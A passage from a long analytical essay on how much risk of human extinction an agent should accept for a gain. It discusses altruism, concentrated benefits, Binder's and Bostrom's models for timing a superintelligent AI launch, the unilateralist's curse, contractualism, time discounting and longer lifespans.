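For a 1% gain, the acceptable risk is 0.99% whether the agent counts only herself, her family or eight billion people, because counting more people increases the expected gain and the expected loss in the same proportion. This is true even if she gives some people's welfare more weight than others'. It is also true for a one-off gain if everyone has 40 years left and receives 0.4 of a year.

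Goetz's reply to the altruist relies on this reasoning. Population cancels out for the same reason in a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones, which weighs faster growth against a risk of extinction. The reply is correct on its own assumptions, and it counts against the expectation that altruism alone will make people cautious.

One of those assumptions is that altruists care about other people's pleasures as much as about their survival. Bergstrom calls concern for another person purely altruistic if it follows that person's own view of how well off they are. He contrasts this with concern focused on safety, which the economist Michael Jones-Lee had analyzed. Jones-Lee found that governments should give some weight to safety-focused concern when they value safety, but should not add purely altruistic concern to people's private valuations.

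Concern for other people's safety also changes how much risk of extinction a person will accept. If Ann gives Bob's survival full weight but doesn't care whether he gets a better phone, extinction would take away 80 years that she values, and the gain is still worth only 0.4 years, so she accepts a 0.50% risk. If she feels the same way about eight billion people, she accepts almost no risk. Goetz could object that she is overriding the preferences of people who want the phone and would take the gamble themselves. But many people care more about whether strangers live than about what strangers own, and the axioms allow this.

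### Private gains and shared losses

The cancellation also depends on everyone receiving the gain. Suppose everyone has 40 years left, but only one person in a thousand receives the gain of 0.4 of a year. A self-regarding winner still accepts a risk of 0.99%. An impartial agent weighs each winner's 0.4 of a year against the 40,000 years that a thousand people would lose, and accepts a risk of about 0.001%, or one in 100,000. In general, if the winners' share of the weighted sum is $s$, the acceptable risk is $gs/(1+gs)$.

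Few people are at either extreme. Bergstrom describes a survey in which Viscusi, Magat and Forrest asked residents of Greensboro, North Carolina, what they would pay to reduce a hazard. They would pay about five times as much to reduce it for everyone in the state as for themselves alone, and about six times as much to reduce it for everyone in the country. The country had nearly forty times as many people as the state, so residents' concern hardly grew with the number of people it covered. Taken at face value, the answer for the country means that all other Americans together mattered to a resident about five times as much as she did to herself.

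The table applies that ratio to everyone else in the population, alongside the two extremes.

| Who receives the 1% lasting gain | Self-regarding winner | Winner with Greensboro weights | Impartial agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.99% | 0.99% | 0.99% |
| One person in ten | 0.99% | 0.25% | 0.10% |
| One person in a thousand | 0.99% | 0.17% | 0.001% |
| One person among eight billion | 0.99% | 0.17% | 1 in 800 billion |

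The Greensboro winner is about six times as careful as a selfish winner, but far less careful than an impartial one. She may be less careful than the table suggests, because the survey was hypothetical and respondents gave up nothing by being generous. A self-regarding person who gains nothing accepts no risk.

A commenter in *Existential risk for non-consequentialists* asked readers to compare two possibilities. In one, 1% of the population takes over the universe. In the other, there is a 99% chance that everyone dies and a 1% chance that everyone takes over the universe together. The commenter thought that egoists would find these about equally bad. A self-described egoist, assuming they would be among the 1%, replied that the first looked really good. The same assumption explains the difference between the selfish and impartial columns of the table. Like Harsanyi's observer, a selfish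 person who didn't know whether she would be a winner would accept exactly the same risk as the impartial agent.

So Goetz's reply works for a technology that improves nearly everyone's life by a similar proportion, but fails to the extent that the benefits are concentrated. Wars are a harder case for him, because if victory makes life 1% better on one side and 1% worse on an equally large and prosperous other side, an impartial agent sees no net gain and accepts no risk. Goetz noticed that an altruist might count the enemy too, but he treated this as another version of the hope that people will stop having conflicts.

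Winners could also compensate others for the risk they impose. Under a test that Bergstrom traces to Kaldor and Hicks, both writing in 1939, a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. Compensation for extinction would have to come in advance, since nobody would be alive to receive it afterwards. If a winner had to compensate 999 other people for the years they could expect to lose, and could transfer welfare to them without waste, her gain would cover the compensation only up to a risk of about 0.001%. A selfish person who had to compensate the others would therefore accept the same maximum risk as an impartial person. Hicks complained that reformers had usually left the losers uncompensated.

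### Different actors, different dangers

Self-interested actors may also take larger risks because they face more dangers than humanity does. One person or country can perish while the rest of humanity survives. Damon Binder's 2021 model of when to launch a superintelligent AI system (one far more capable than people) accounts for this difference. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) describes Binder's model as a minimal one that weighs the risk of waiting against the one-time risk of launching.

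In Binder's model, humanity faces a constant background hazard rate $\delta$, and it can launch the system at any time. If the system works, humanity achieves its full potential. If it fails, everyone dies. The risk of failure, $r$, falls at a yearly rate $\lambda$ as safety research advances. The chance of surviving until a launch at time $T$ and then succeeding is

$$P(T) = e^{-\delta T}\left(1 - r_0 e^{-\lambda T}\right),$$

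where $r_0$ is the risk of failure today. Waiting slightly longer loses some of this chance at the rate $\delta(1-r)$, because humanity may die before the launch, and gains some at the rate $\lambda r$, because the launch becomes safer. The best time to launch is when the two are equal, which gives

$$r^* = \frac{\delta}{\delta+\lambda}.$$

If safety improves by 10% a year and the background hazard is 0.1% a year, humanity should launch once the risk of failure has fallen to about 1%. An actor who faces a hazard of 1% a year should launch at about 9%. Binder's example of such an actor is a government that is under threat of nuclear war and may care more about its own survival than about humanity's.

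The government's interests conflict considerably with humanity's. Reducing the risk from 9% to 1% would take about 22 years. Waiting that long would raise humanity's chance of success from 91% to 97%, but it would cut the government's own chance from 91% to 79%. The government could therefore want to launch two decades too early even if it valued the technology no more highly than anyone else did and expected no larger share of the benefits.

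Binder worried that sharing safety techniques could make matters worse by lowering the risk enough to tempt a selfish actor but not enough to make launching right for humanity. Suppose a new technique reduces the risk from 15% to 5%. In the model, the government would have waited five years without the technique and launched when the risk had fallen to 9%. With it, the government launches immediately at 5%, so humanity is still safer. Sharing the technique does harm only if something else, such as a treaty, would have stopped the launch during those five years.

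The formula also shows why individuals disagree. If the technology would end most ordinary deaths, someone with a 10% chance of dying each year, which is typical for people in their late eighties, should accept a 50% risk. Bostrom argues more generally that old, ill or miserable people have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch than young and comfortable people. Giving extra weight to the worst off, as prioritarians do, can therefore raise the acceptable risk of extinction, although concern for others rarely has this effect.

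Bostrom also considers people who care about their relatives. A grandmother may prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while her grandchildren may prefer an earlier one for hers, and he thinks the total effect may be "roughly a wash". Their preferences still move closer together, so families should disagree less than selfish individuals would, even if the average preference doesn't change. He sets aside the extra profit and glory that may go to those who launch the system, though these could matter more to the people making the decision than anyone's life expectancy does.

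Binder's model applies only to technologies that protect people. A better music player doesn't reduce the background hazard, so people who wait for a safer one lose only the enjoyment of it in the meantime. Binder also assumes that one successful launch removes every other danger. If it removed only half of them, the acceptable risk would be smaller.

### When everyone acts for the common good

A group of impartial people can still take too many gambles if any one of them can act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several actors who each estimate the value of some initiative and go ahead if the estimate is positive. All of them want what is best for everyone, but their estimates contain random errors. If the initiative is actually harmful and each of $N$ actors independently has a probability $p$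 of thinking it good, the probability that at least one goes ahead is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If each actor has a 10% chance of misjudging, someone acts in 41% of cases when there are five actors and in 88% when there are twenty. The name "unilateralist's curse" comes from the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who has most overestimated the item's value. In one example, twenty nations can each cool the planet by releasing sulfate particles, nineteen decide against it, and the twentieth goes ahead. In another, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two in 1859 and thought they could do little harm.

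The 41% figure depends on the actors' errors being independent. If all five rely on the same safety report, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance that someone acts will be closer to 10%. In that case, consulting one another won't help them much.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They could share their evidence, though sharing evidence about a dangerous technology may be dangerous. They could each ask what the initiative is probably worth if everyone else has judged it not worth doing. Or they could keep their own opinions and let the group decide. If the five actors held a majority vote, at least three would have to misjudge for the initiative to go ahead, and the probability of a mistake would fall from 41% to about 0.9%.

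It is less clear who should vote. A vote among those able to act leaves out people who never developed the ability because they thought the initiative was a bad idea, so it favors enthusiasts. It also leaves out everyone else whom the decision affects. If the risk is extinction, that is nearly everyone alive. But a nation that intends to go ahead whatever the result has a weak claim to take part.

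One objection is that progress has often depended on people who ignored the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successful mavericks may be more memorable, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a little recklessness helped. The history of mavericks also makes gambles with extinction look safer than they are. Historians can compare the mavericks who did good with those who did harm, such as the people who introduced rabbits to Australia, but nobody could have recorded a gamble that killed everyone.

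Institutions already deal with much of the problem. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) points out that a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such dangers. An entrepreneur with an idea that most people think is worthless will probably fail, but society benefits from having many people try. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where these safeguards are weak, particularly for small chances of extreme harm, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. A new technology that might end all life could easily involve all three. Experts have little data about extreme harms and have to rely on models, so their estimates differ more widely and the most optimistic one is likely to be further from the truth.

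### Limits on what people may do to one another

A weighted sum allows many small benefits to outweigh a grave harm to one person, which contractualists reject. In T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, presented in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if it cannot be justified to other people, because someone could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. People may object only on behalf of a single individual, and they cannot combine small objections into a large one.

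Rethink Priorities, a research organization, illustrates the theory with Scanlon's example of Jones, a technician getting painful electric shocks from equipment broadcasting the World Cup final. Stopping the shocks means interrupting the broadcast for ten minutes. Under the theory, Jones should get help even if millions of viewers would together lose more than he would gain, because none of them individually has an objection nearly as strong as his.

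Whether contractualism rules out gambles with extinction depends largely on whether people's objections concern what they can expect beforehand or what happens to them in the end. Rethink Priorities favors the first version, called ex ante contractualism, partly because it permits vaccination. A mass vaccination program will almost certainly harm a few people badly, but it can be in everyone's interest beforehand. A contractualist who judges by the results has trouble explaining why those few have no legitimate complaint.

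But if vaccination is acceptable for that reason, so is the standard gamble when everyone shares the gain. At any risk below 0.99%, each person is better off in expectation. Ex ante contractualists would then agree with Goetz, at least about people who care only about their own prospects.

Contractualists might even allow more risk than an impartial agent would when only one person gains. Suppose the risk is 0.001%. Each of the others can expect to lose about three and a half hours of life, while the winner would miss out on nearly five months without the gamble. An impartial agent adds up everyone's losses, but a strict contractualist can't. If only the largest individual objection mattered, the winner could raise the risk until one other person's expected loss equaled her own expected gain, which happens at 0.50%, however many billions of people she endangers.

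Scanlon's theory doesn't commit him to this, because reasonable objections can depend on people's status and claims as well as the size of their losses. Stopping someone from endangering others for her own benefit needs less justification than endangering them. Some contractualists also let the number of people affected count when the harms are similar enough. These replies probably save the theory, but they rely on considerations that the calculation of expected losses leaves out.

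Another approach is to require consent. A surgeon may expose a patient to a serious risk only if the patient agrees, even if the operation would be good for them. Applied to extinction, this rule would require the agreement of everyone on Earth, including small children, who can't give it. It would also give everyone a veto, which creates the reverse of the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues note that when any member of a group can block an initiative, the most pessimistic member decides, and good initiatives fail. Someone would almost certainly veto even a technology that reduced the risk of extinction.

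The more basic difficulty is that almost every activity imposes some risk on people who haven't agreed to it. Requiring their consent would therefore forbid driving, as would Gewirth's right if it covered every risk of death. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggested in 2003 that people may expose others to a risk if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to everyone's advantage. On this view, driving is acceptable because pedestrians also benefit from buses, ambulances and deliveries, but a private gamble with extinction is not, unless others get something comparable in return.

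A simple exemption for tiny risks would not work as well. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone is small enough for most people to ignore, and each person's expected loss from it is about a second of life. But if all eight billion people each took such a chance once, the probability that anyone survived would be about 0.03%.

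## Choosing how much the future counts

The calculations so far have counted a good year the same whether it comes next week or in 40 years. Goetz expected rational agents to give less weight to distant years, probably reducing the weight by a fixed proportion for each year of delay.

Economists call this discounting. At a discount rate of $\rho$ a year, welfare $t$ years from now has weight $e^{-\rho t}$. At 3%, a good year counts half as much if it is 23 years away and about 5% as much if it is a century away.

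### Hazard, growth and pure time preference

The least controversial reason to discount the future is that it may not arrive. A payment with a 60% chance of arriving is worth 60% of a certain one to someone who cares about the average result. Similarly, if civilization faces the same risk of ending each year, its chance of still existing falls exponentially over time, so an agent who maximizes expected utility will give later years less weight even if she cares about them just as much.

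The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, included a 0.1% annual risk of human extinction in its discount rate. This implies about a 90% chance of surviving a century and a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years. Beard and Kaczmarek point out in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* that this risk is larger than it sounds, because if it were accurate today, people would be more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car crash. They also stress that the allowance for extinction should cover only background dangers. An agent who raised her discount rate to reflect the gamble she is considering would treat the lives it endangers as less valuable because it endangers them.

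People may also discount because they expect later generations to be richer. Economists usually write the discount rate for consumption as

$$r = \delta + \eta g,$$

where $\delta$ is the rate of pure time preference, $g$ is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and $\eta$ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. If $\eta$ is 1 and consumption grows by 2% a year, people will be twice as rich in 35 years and an extra dollar will do them half as much good.

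This is a good reason not to save too many dollars for them, but it doesn't justify caring less about their extinction, which would take away their whole lives. If wealth makes their lives better, they have more to lose than people do today. The standard case measures everything in welfare, so $\eta g$ drops out.

Pure time preference is much harder to justify, because it gives later welfare less weight even when that welfare is certain and its recipients are no richer. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) called the practice "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. Twenty years later, the economist Roy Harrod called it "a polite expression for rapacity and the conquest of reason by passion".

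Ramsey had sounded quite different in an earlier talk to a private discussion society in Cambridge. He said that he saw the world in perspective, in time as well as in space, and that the eventual death of everything had a present value of "almost nothing" at compound discount. He may have changed his mind, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) prefers the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that Ramsey was describing his own discount rate in the talk and society's in the paper. The two statements would then be consistent, because a person can care little about the distant future and still think that a government should give it more weight.

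### The standard case at different rates

Suppose that an impartial agent counts everyone who will ever live, including people not yet born, and that the population stays the same size forever, with lives as good as today's. For each person alive at any one time, the future is then worth

$$L = \int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\,dt = \frac{1}{\rho}$$

years. Everyone alive today is offered the one-off gain of 0.4 of a year. The table compares this agent with the self-regarding person who has 40 years left and discounts them at the same rate.

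| Discount rate | Value of one person's 40 years | Risk that person accepts | Value of the endless future | Risk the impartial agent accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.3 years | 1.69% | 33 years | 1.2% |
| 1% | 33.0 years | 1.20% | 100 years | 0.40% |
| 0.1% | 39.2 years | 1.01% | 1,000 years | 0.04% |
| 0% | 40 years | 0.99% | infinite | none |

At a discount rate of 3%, which Bostrom also uses in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the entire future is worth less than 40 undiscounted years. An impartial agent, who cares about every later generation, will therefore take a larger risk at this rate than a selfish person who does not discount at all. At the Stern Review's 0.1%, the impartial agent accepts only about a thirtieth as much risk as at 3%. In Ramsey's illustration, welfare loses half its weight every hundred years, which corresponds to a rate of about 0.7% and an acceptable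 risk of 0.28%.

None of this changes the acceptable risk for the lasting gain, which is 0.99% at any positive discount rate, because the rate cancels out of the formula just as the number of people did. If the rate is zero and there is no hazard, the formula no longer works, because the future is infinitely valuable with or without the gain.

### Does rational discounting have to be exponential?

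Goetz wrote that time discounting is always exponential, "because non-asymptotic functions don't make sense". He presumably meant that the weights have to shrink toward zero. But many non-exponential functions do that too, such as the hyperbola $1/(1+kt)$, which falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

A better argument comes from Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, who asked when a person who makes the best plan for the future will still want to follow it later. Suppose that the weight of a future year depends only on how far away it is. In 1956, someone deciding how much to consume in 1957 and in 1958 compares a year that is one year away with a year that is two years away. In 1957 the same two years are zero years and one year away. For the decision to stay the same, the ratio between the weights has to stay the same too. If $\lambda(t)$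 is the weight at a distance of $t$ years and $\lambda(0)$ is 1, then

$$\frac{\lambda(2)}{\lambda(1)} = \frac{\lambda(1)}{\lambda(0)}, \quad \text{so} \quad \lambda(2) = \lambda(1)^2.$$

Repeating the argument for later years gives $\lambda(t) = \lambda(1)^t$, which is exponential discounting. Ramsey had already seen the problem with using a different rate for the more distant future. If people in 1928 used a high rate for the first fifty years and a lower one after that, they would compare 2000 and 2050 at the lower rate, but people in 2000 would compare them at the higher rate.

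Many people do not discount exponentially. *Hyperbolic discounting* (Said, 2018) describes the psychologist George Ainslie's finding that a lot of people prefer $50 now to $100 in six months, but don't prefer $50 in three months to $100 in nine. Hyperbolic discounting can produce both preferences. If $k$ is 0.25 a month, the $100 in six months is worth $40 today, which is less than $50. But $50 in three months is worth about $29 today, and $100 in nine months about $31. If such a person picks the $100 and can reconsider after three months, she will want the $50 instead.

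Strotz's result is not enough to support Goetz's argument. It allows a discount rate of zero, since an agent who counts all years equally never has to revise a plan for this reason. It also applies only to weights that depend on distance from the present. Strotz gave the example of a man who looks forward to drinking champagne on September 26 because it is his birthday. The weight he gives that day is tied to the date and doesn't change as the day approaches, so it can take any value without causing inconsistency.

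Strotz also did not think that people whose plans change are necessarily irrational. He thought they should expect to want to change their plans, and either remove their later options, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast, or choose a plan they will actually follow.

### When the hazard rate is uncertain

Even an agent with no pure time preference can rationally discount the future at a falling rate if she does not know how dangerous the world is. In *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, Sozou (1998) showed that a known, constant hazard leads to exponential discounting, while an uncertain one makes the discount rate fall with delay. The economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar conclusion about uncertain interest rates in the same year.

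Suppose an agent thinks there is an even chance that humanity's hazard rate is 3% or 0.1% a year. The probability that humanity survives for $t$ years is

$$S(t) = \tfrac12 e^{-0.03t} + \tfrac12 e^{-0.001t}.$$

The average hazard today is 1.55%. If the true hazard is 3%, humanity has only a 5% chance of lasting a century, and if it is 0.1%, the chance is 90%. So if people are still alive in a hundred years, the agent should be about 95% sure that the true hazard is the lower one. The average hazard then falls to 0.25%, and after two hundred years it is 0.11%.

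This greatly changes the acceptable risk. The endless future is worth 33 years in one case and 1,000 in the other, an average of 517, so the agent should accept a 0.08% risk for the one-off gain. If she used the average hazard of 1.55% instead, the future would be worth 65 years and she would accept a 0.62% risk, about eight times as much. The safer case dominates the average of 517 because it contains nearly all the years that humanity might still have.

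Her plans are consistent even though her discount rate falls. In a hundred years she would use a lower rate, but only because she would have learned something from humanity's survival, and she can take that into account now. Strotz's problem arises when the weights change without the agent learning anything.

For the same reason, uncertain hazards do not fully justify the choices of Ainslie's subjects, although Said suggests that hyperbolic discounting may be rational. Uncertainty can explain why someone would choose $50 now over $100 in six months, yet plan to wait for $100 in nine months rather than take $50 in three. It can't explain why she would change her mind after three months, because if the deal has survived that long, she has more reason to trust it.

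### Caring less about a changed self

Goetz gave another argument for discounting that he thought would apply even to agents with no time preference. People change, and he reasoned that the less a future self resembles the present one, the less it should count in the present self's utility function. He called this identity discounting, and added that there would be little point in living without changing.

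Parfit had made a more careful case in *Reasons and Persons*. He held that what matters in a person's survival is psychological links, such as memories, intentions and traits of character, rather than some further fact about being the same person. Direct links come in degrees and usually weaken over time. Parfit argued that if these links are part of why people should care specially about their own futures, it can be rational to care less when there will be fewer of them. This discount depends on the links rather than on time itself, so it would not apply to someone who never changed.

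If a selfish person's connection to her future self faded by 5% a year, her remaining 40 years would be worth only about 17 to her now. The risk she accepts for the one-off gain would rise from 0.99% to 2.3%. Identity discounting gives an impartial agent no reason to accept more risk, because she counts the welfare of whoever lives those later years, however weakly that person is connected to her.

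Parfit did not want his argument to excuse recklessness. He imagined a boy who starts smoking and hardly cares that he may suffer for it 50 years later. Parfit thought that if the boy's older self is almost like another person to him, then harming that older self is wrong in the same way as harming someone else. Protecting a person's later years becomes more of a moral matter as her selfish reason to do so weakens.

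There are good reasons to doubt that selfish concern should fade at all. An unbroken chain of gradual changes links every old person to their younger self, even if few direct links remain, and someone might think that the chain is what matters. Bernard Williams pointed out in *The Self and the Future* (1970) that a person who learns he will be tortured tomorrow is not comforted by hearing that he will lose his memories, and then his character, before the torture begins. People also often work hard to change themselves. A medical student who gives up her twenties to become a surgeon does not usually care less about her future self because that self will be so different.

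Psychologists have tested whether people who feel closer to their future selves are more patient. In 2009 Hal Ersner-Hershfield and colleagues asked people to show how similar they felt to themselves in ten years by choosing one of seven pairs of circles with different degrees of overlap. Those who chose more overlap were more willing to wait for money. In another sample, people who chose more overlap had more savings, even after the researchers allowed for age and education. In 2011 Daniel Bartels and Oleg Urminsky found that students who had read that graduation would change their identity were less willing to wait for a larger reward.

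In another experiment from 2011, Hershfield and colleagues used virtual reality to show some students an aged version of their own face. These students put an average of $172 out of $1,000 into a retirement account, while students who saw their present face put in $80. However, the money was imaginary, there were only about 50 students, and a wrinkled face may simply remind people that they will need a pension. A 2003 study by Shane Frederick found almost no relationship between how similar people expected to be to their future selves and how steeply they discounted money.

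A sense of connection to one's future self probably affects patience, though the evidence is mixed. This would support identity discounting only as a description of how people treat their future, not as a guide to how they should. The students who saved more after seeing an aged image of their own face may have been correcting a failure of imagination, which is what Ramsey thought time preference was.

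### Is pure time preference defensible?

Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018), in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?*, argue for neutrality by comparing two lives that are identical except for their date of birth. At a pure discount rate of 2%, a life that starts in 35 years counts half as much as one that starts today. They call this discrimination by date of birth and find it hard to think of a serious ethical argument for it. In their view, people's impatience about their own pleasures does not justify giving less weight to other people's lives.

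Beard and Kaczmarek defend the view that people living now have reason to be more concerned about present welfare than about future welfare, as parents are more concerned about their own children. They agree that it would be absurd to think present welfare is simply better.

They consider several grounds for this concern. Later people may never exist, and if they do, they will probably be better off. The living also have special duties to those around them. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen extends these duties to whole generations, since the next generation are the children of people living now and later ones will be more distant relations. But he admits that this argument depends on distance in the family tree, not in time. Critics can similarly object that the other grounds concern wealth and probability, not time. Beard and Kaczmarek partly accept this objection, but think the grounds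 are stronger together because they all reflect the fact that people can affect only what comes after them.

Beard and Kaczmarek's central argument uses a mining accident. Injured miners lie in two shafts, A and B, and a narrow tunnel lets rescuers pass from A to B but not back. A rescuer in A can help only one person. People already in B may also help the miners there, but only people in A can help the miners in A. So although every miner's life is equally valuable, they think the rescuer should care more about those in A. The present is like shaft A, since future people can help one another but can't help people alive today.

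This argument is reasonable for poverty or disease, where later generations will have their own doctors and money. It works badly for extinction, because if everyone dies now there will be no rescuers in shaft B. Only people alive today can protect later generations from a disaster that happens today. Beard and Kaczmarek also leave open what their argument implies if future people could help one another but would not.

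Some economists also defend discounting as fairer to the present generation. Kenneth Arrow imagined an investment that only the present generation can make, in which each unit that people give up yields a small benefit every year forever. Without discounting, the endless benefits outweigh almost any sacrifice, and Arrow thought this would put an unacceptable strain on the people investing. Ramsey's own example shows how large the sacrifice could be. By his rule, a family with an income of £500 a year should save about £300 of it, which he admitted was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

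Parfit replied that people who make arguments of this kind should say directly that no generation has to sacrifice more than a certain amount. That limits what morality can demand, but it does not imply that a death in 300 years matters less than one in 200. Refusing the standard gamble hardly tests this limit, because it means forgoing only five months' worth of extra welfare.

Special concern for living people would not justify a discount rate of 3% in any case. Suppose an agent uses the Stern Review's hazard and gives full weight to the 40 years that living people have left, and half weight to everything after that. The future is then worth about 520 years instead of 1,000, and the acceptable risk for the one-off gain rises from 0.04% to 0.08%. A discount rate of 3% would instead raise the acceptable risk to 1.2%, because each century would count a twentieth as much as the one before.

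Beard and Kaczmarek conclude that pure time preference only slightly weakens the case for preventing extinction, and may make preventing it more important compared with other ways of improving the distant future. The second claim is plausible. The first depends on the kind of gain and the rate of time preference. It holds for a lasting gain, because the rate doesn't change the acceptable risk. For a one-off gain, the acceptable risk differs about thirtyfold between rates of 0.1% and 3%.

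### How possible extinction keeps the total finite

Goetz feared that without discounting, the interests of future generations would so outweigh an agent's own that she would hardly bother to work out what she wanted. Arrow took a more technical worry from the economist Tjalling Koopmans. If humanity lasts forever, the undiscounted total of welfare is infinite, and it stays infinite if everyone becomes 1% better off. Koopmans showed that, under some standard conditions, any consistent ranking of endless futures must favor earlier welfare at least some of the time.

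Chichilnisky and colleagues answer that humanity will not last forever, because the sun will change and asteroids or supervolcanoes may end it sooner. Like the version of Harsanyi's observer that includes possible people, they weight each generation's welfare by the probability that the generation will exist. Peter Hammond had discussed this answer with Arrow over lunches at Stanford, and they had planned to write about it together.

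The expected total is then finite if there are limits to how good or bad any one person's life can be and the expected number of people who will ever live is finite. If no life can contribute more than some amount $B$ in either direction, the expected total cannot exceed $B$ times the expected number of people in either direction. The agent can then treat everyone who will exist equally, whenever they are born, and still compare one future with another.

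Arrow's other worry, about excessive sacrifice, becomes less serious but remains. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, a benefit that lasts as long as humanity does is worth a thousand times its yearly amount. A sacrifice that returns only 0.2% a year is therefore worth making, unless those who make it are much poorer than those who benefit.

The condition about numbers is also stricter than it looks. If the population grew by 1% a year forever while the hazard stayed at 0.1%, the expected number of people would be infinite. It can be infinite even if the population never grows. Sozou showed that if the possible hazard rates follow an exponential distribution with an average of $k$, the chance of surviving for $t$ years is $1/(1+kt)$. With an average hazard of 1% a year, humanity has a 50% chance of lasting a century and a 9% chance of lasting a thousand years. It is certain to die out eventually,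 but the probability of survival falls so slowly that the expected number of years is infinite. An impartial agent who believed this would refuse any one-off gain that carried a risk of extinction.

She can avoid that conclusion if she is confident that the hazard will always stay above some level, as the aging of the sun suggests. But that level might be very low. If the hazard is one in a million a year, the future of a constant population is worth a million years, and the acceptable risk for the one-off gain is one in 2.5 million.

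## How a longer life changes the risk an agent will accept

An impartial agent who doesn't discount the future should refuse almost any risk of extinction for an ordinary one-off gain. A self-regarding agent would lose only her own remaining years, but she might become careful too if she had enough of them.

Goetz mainly replied that lifespan cancels out, because someone who lives longer also enjoys a better music player for longer. He admitted that a longer-lived person might be less willing to risk everything for a temporary benefit. But he thought that benefits usually grow. For example, the discovery of the law of gravity helps people more today than it did in the 17th century.

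### Three gambles

The person in the standard case has 40 years left to live, while a second person has 1,400. Both are self-regarding and neither discounts the future.

| What the gamble offers | Acceptable risk with 40 years left | Acceptable risk with 1,400 years left |
|---|---|---|
| A lasting gain of 1% | 0.99% | 0.99% |
| A one-off gain of 0.4 of a year | 0.99% | 0.029% |
| A life of 1,400 more years | 97% | 0% |

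As in the earlier comparison of 40 years with 80, lifespan does not affect the risk a selfish person will accept for a lasting gain, but she accepts less risk for a one-off gain the longer she has left to live. With 1,400 years left, she accepts only about one chance in 3,500 of extinction for the one-off gain. If the gamble is the only way to get a 1,400-year life, however, a selfish person with 40 years left will accept a risk of up to 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. Someone who already has 1,400 years gains nothing from that gamble.

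Goetz was right about weapons that protect their owners. Suppose a person has a 10% chance of dying in a war, and a new bomb would remove this danger but might ignite the atmosphere. She should accept up to a 10% risk of ignition whether she would otherwise live for 40 years or 1,400, because she would lose the same number of years whether the war or the bomb killed her.

His argument was weaker for benefits that grow. Suppose an improvement starts from nothing and adds half a percentage point to a person's welfare every ten years. Over 40 years it is worth 0.4 of a year, as in the standard case. Over 1,400 years it is worth 490 years, so the acceptable risk rises to 26%. But people who refuse a dangerous way of making a discovery usually only delay the discovery. If Newton had not published his law of gravity in 1687, someone else would probably have found it within a few decades, and people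 today would be about as well off.

If the standard 1% improvement will be available safely in ten years, taking the risk now gains only a tenth of a year, however long the person lives. The acceptable risk is then 0.25% for someone with 40 years left and 0.007% for someone with 1,400. Long-lived people can wait for a safer way of getting almost anything, which is probably the best reason to expect them to be careful.

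Goetz expected rational agents to discount the future, and discounting removes most of this effect. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of life are worth only about 33 undiscounted years to the person who will live them, and an endless life is worth about the same. Her acceptable risk for the one-off gain is therefore 1.2%.

### Gambling for a longer life

The figure of 1,400 years comes from Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He considers a superintelligent AI system that might kill everyone but might also produce medicine that stops people from aging. Without the system, he assumes, the average person has about 40 years left, since life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 worldwide and the median age is a little over 30. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have about a 0.07% chance of dying each year, mostly from external causes such as accidents. If everyone's yearly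 risk stayed at that level, they could expect to live another 1/0.0007 years, or about 1,400.

Bostrom takes a person-affecting stance in this paper, so he counts only people already alive. He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as the possibility that we live in a simulation. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that refusing to build the system is not a safe choice for any of them. He compares AI development to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal heart condition, and prefers this to critics' comparison with Russian roulette.

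His simplest model asks whether to launch the system now or never. Let $m_0$ be a person's yearly chance of dying without the system and $m_1$ the chance after a successful launch, and let $q_0$ and $q_1$ be the quality of life in each case. A launch raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if the risk of killing everyone is below

$$r^* = 1-\frac{q_0\,m_1}{q_1\,m_0}.$$

With hazard rates of 1/1,400 and 1/40 and no change in quality of life, the highest risk of death the agent would accept is 97%. If the new medicine added only 20 years to the average person's 40, that maximum would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

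Discounting lowers these figures, because most of the extra years are far away. The discount rate $\rho$ works like an extra hazard, so Bostrom adds it to both hazard rates. At 3% and with equal quality,

$$r^* = 1-\frac{m_1+\rho}{m_0+\rho} = 1-\frac{0.0307}{0.055} \approx 44\%.$$

At a discount rate of 3%, the long life is worth about 33 years and the ordinary one about 18. The acceptable risk is 61% at a rate of 1.5% and 32% at 5%. These figures assume that people without the system face a 2.5% chance of dying every year, so some die soon and others live much longer than 40 years. A person who could count on exactly 40 years would value them at 23 years at the 3% rate, and her acceptable risk would be about 28%.

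A better life pushes the other way. If life after a successful launch is twice as good, the 44% rises to 72%.

Diminishing returns to extra years also lower the acceptable risk. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once, even if winning also brought $10,000. He models this by raising the number of discounted, quality-adjusted years to a power below one. He uses 0.74, which is within the range of 0.65 to 0.85 that health economists have typically estimated. Someone with this utility function would accept at most a 40% risk of death for a doubled lifespan. For the 1,400 years, her acceptable risk falls from 97% to 93% without discounting, and from 44% to 35% at a discount rate of 3%.

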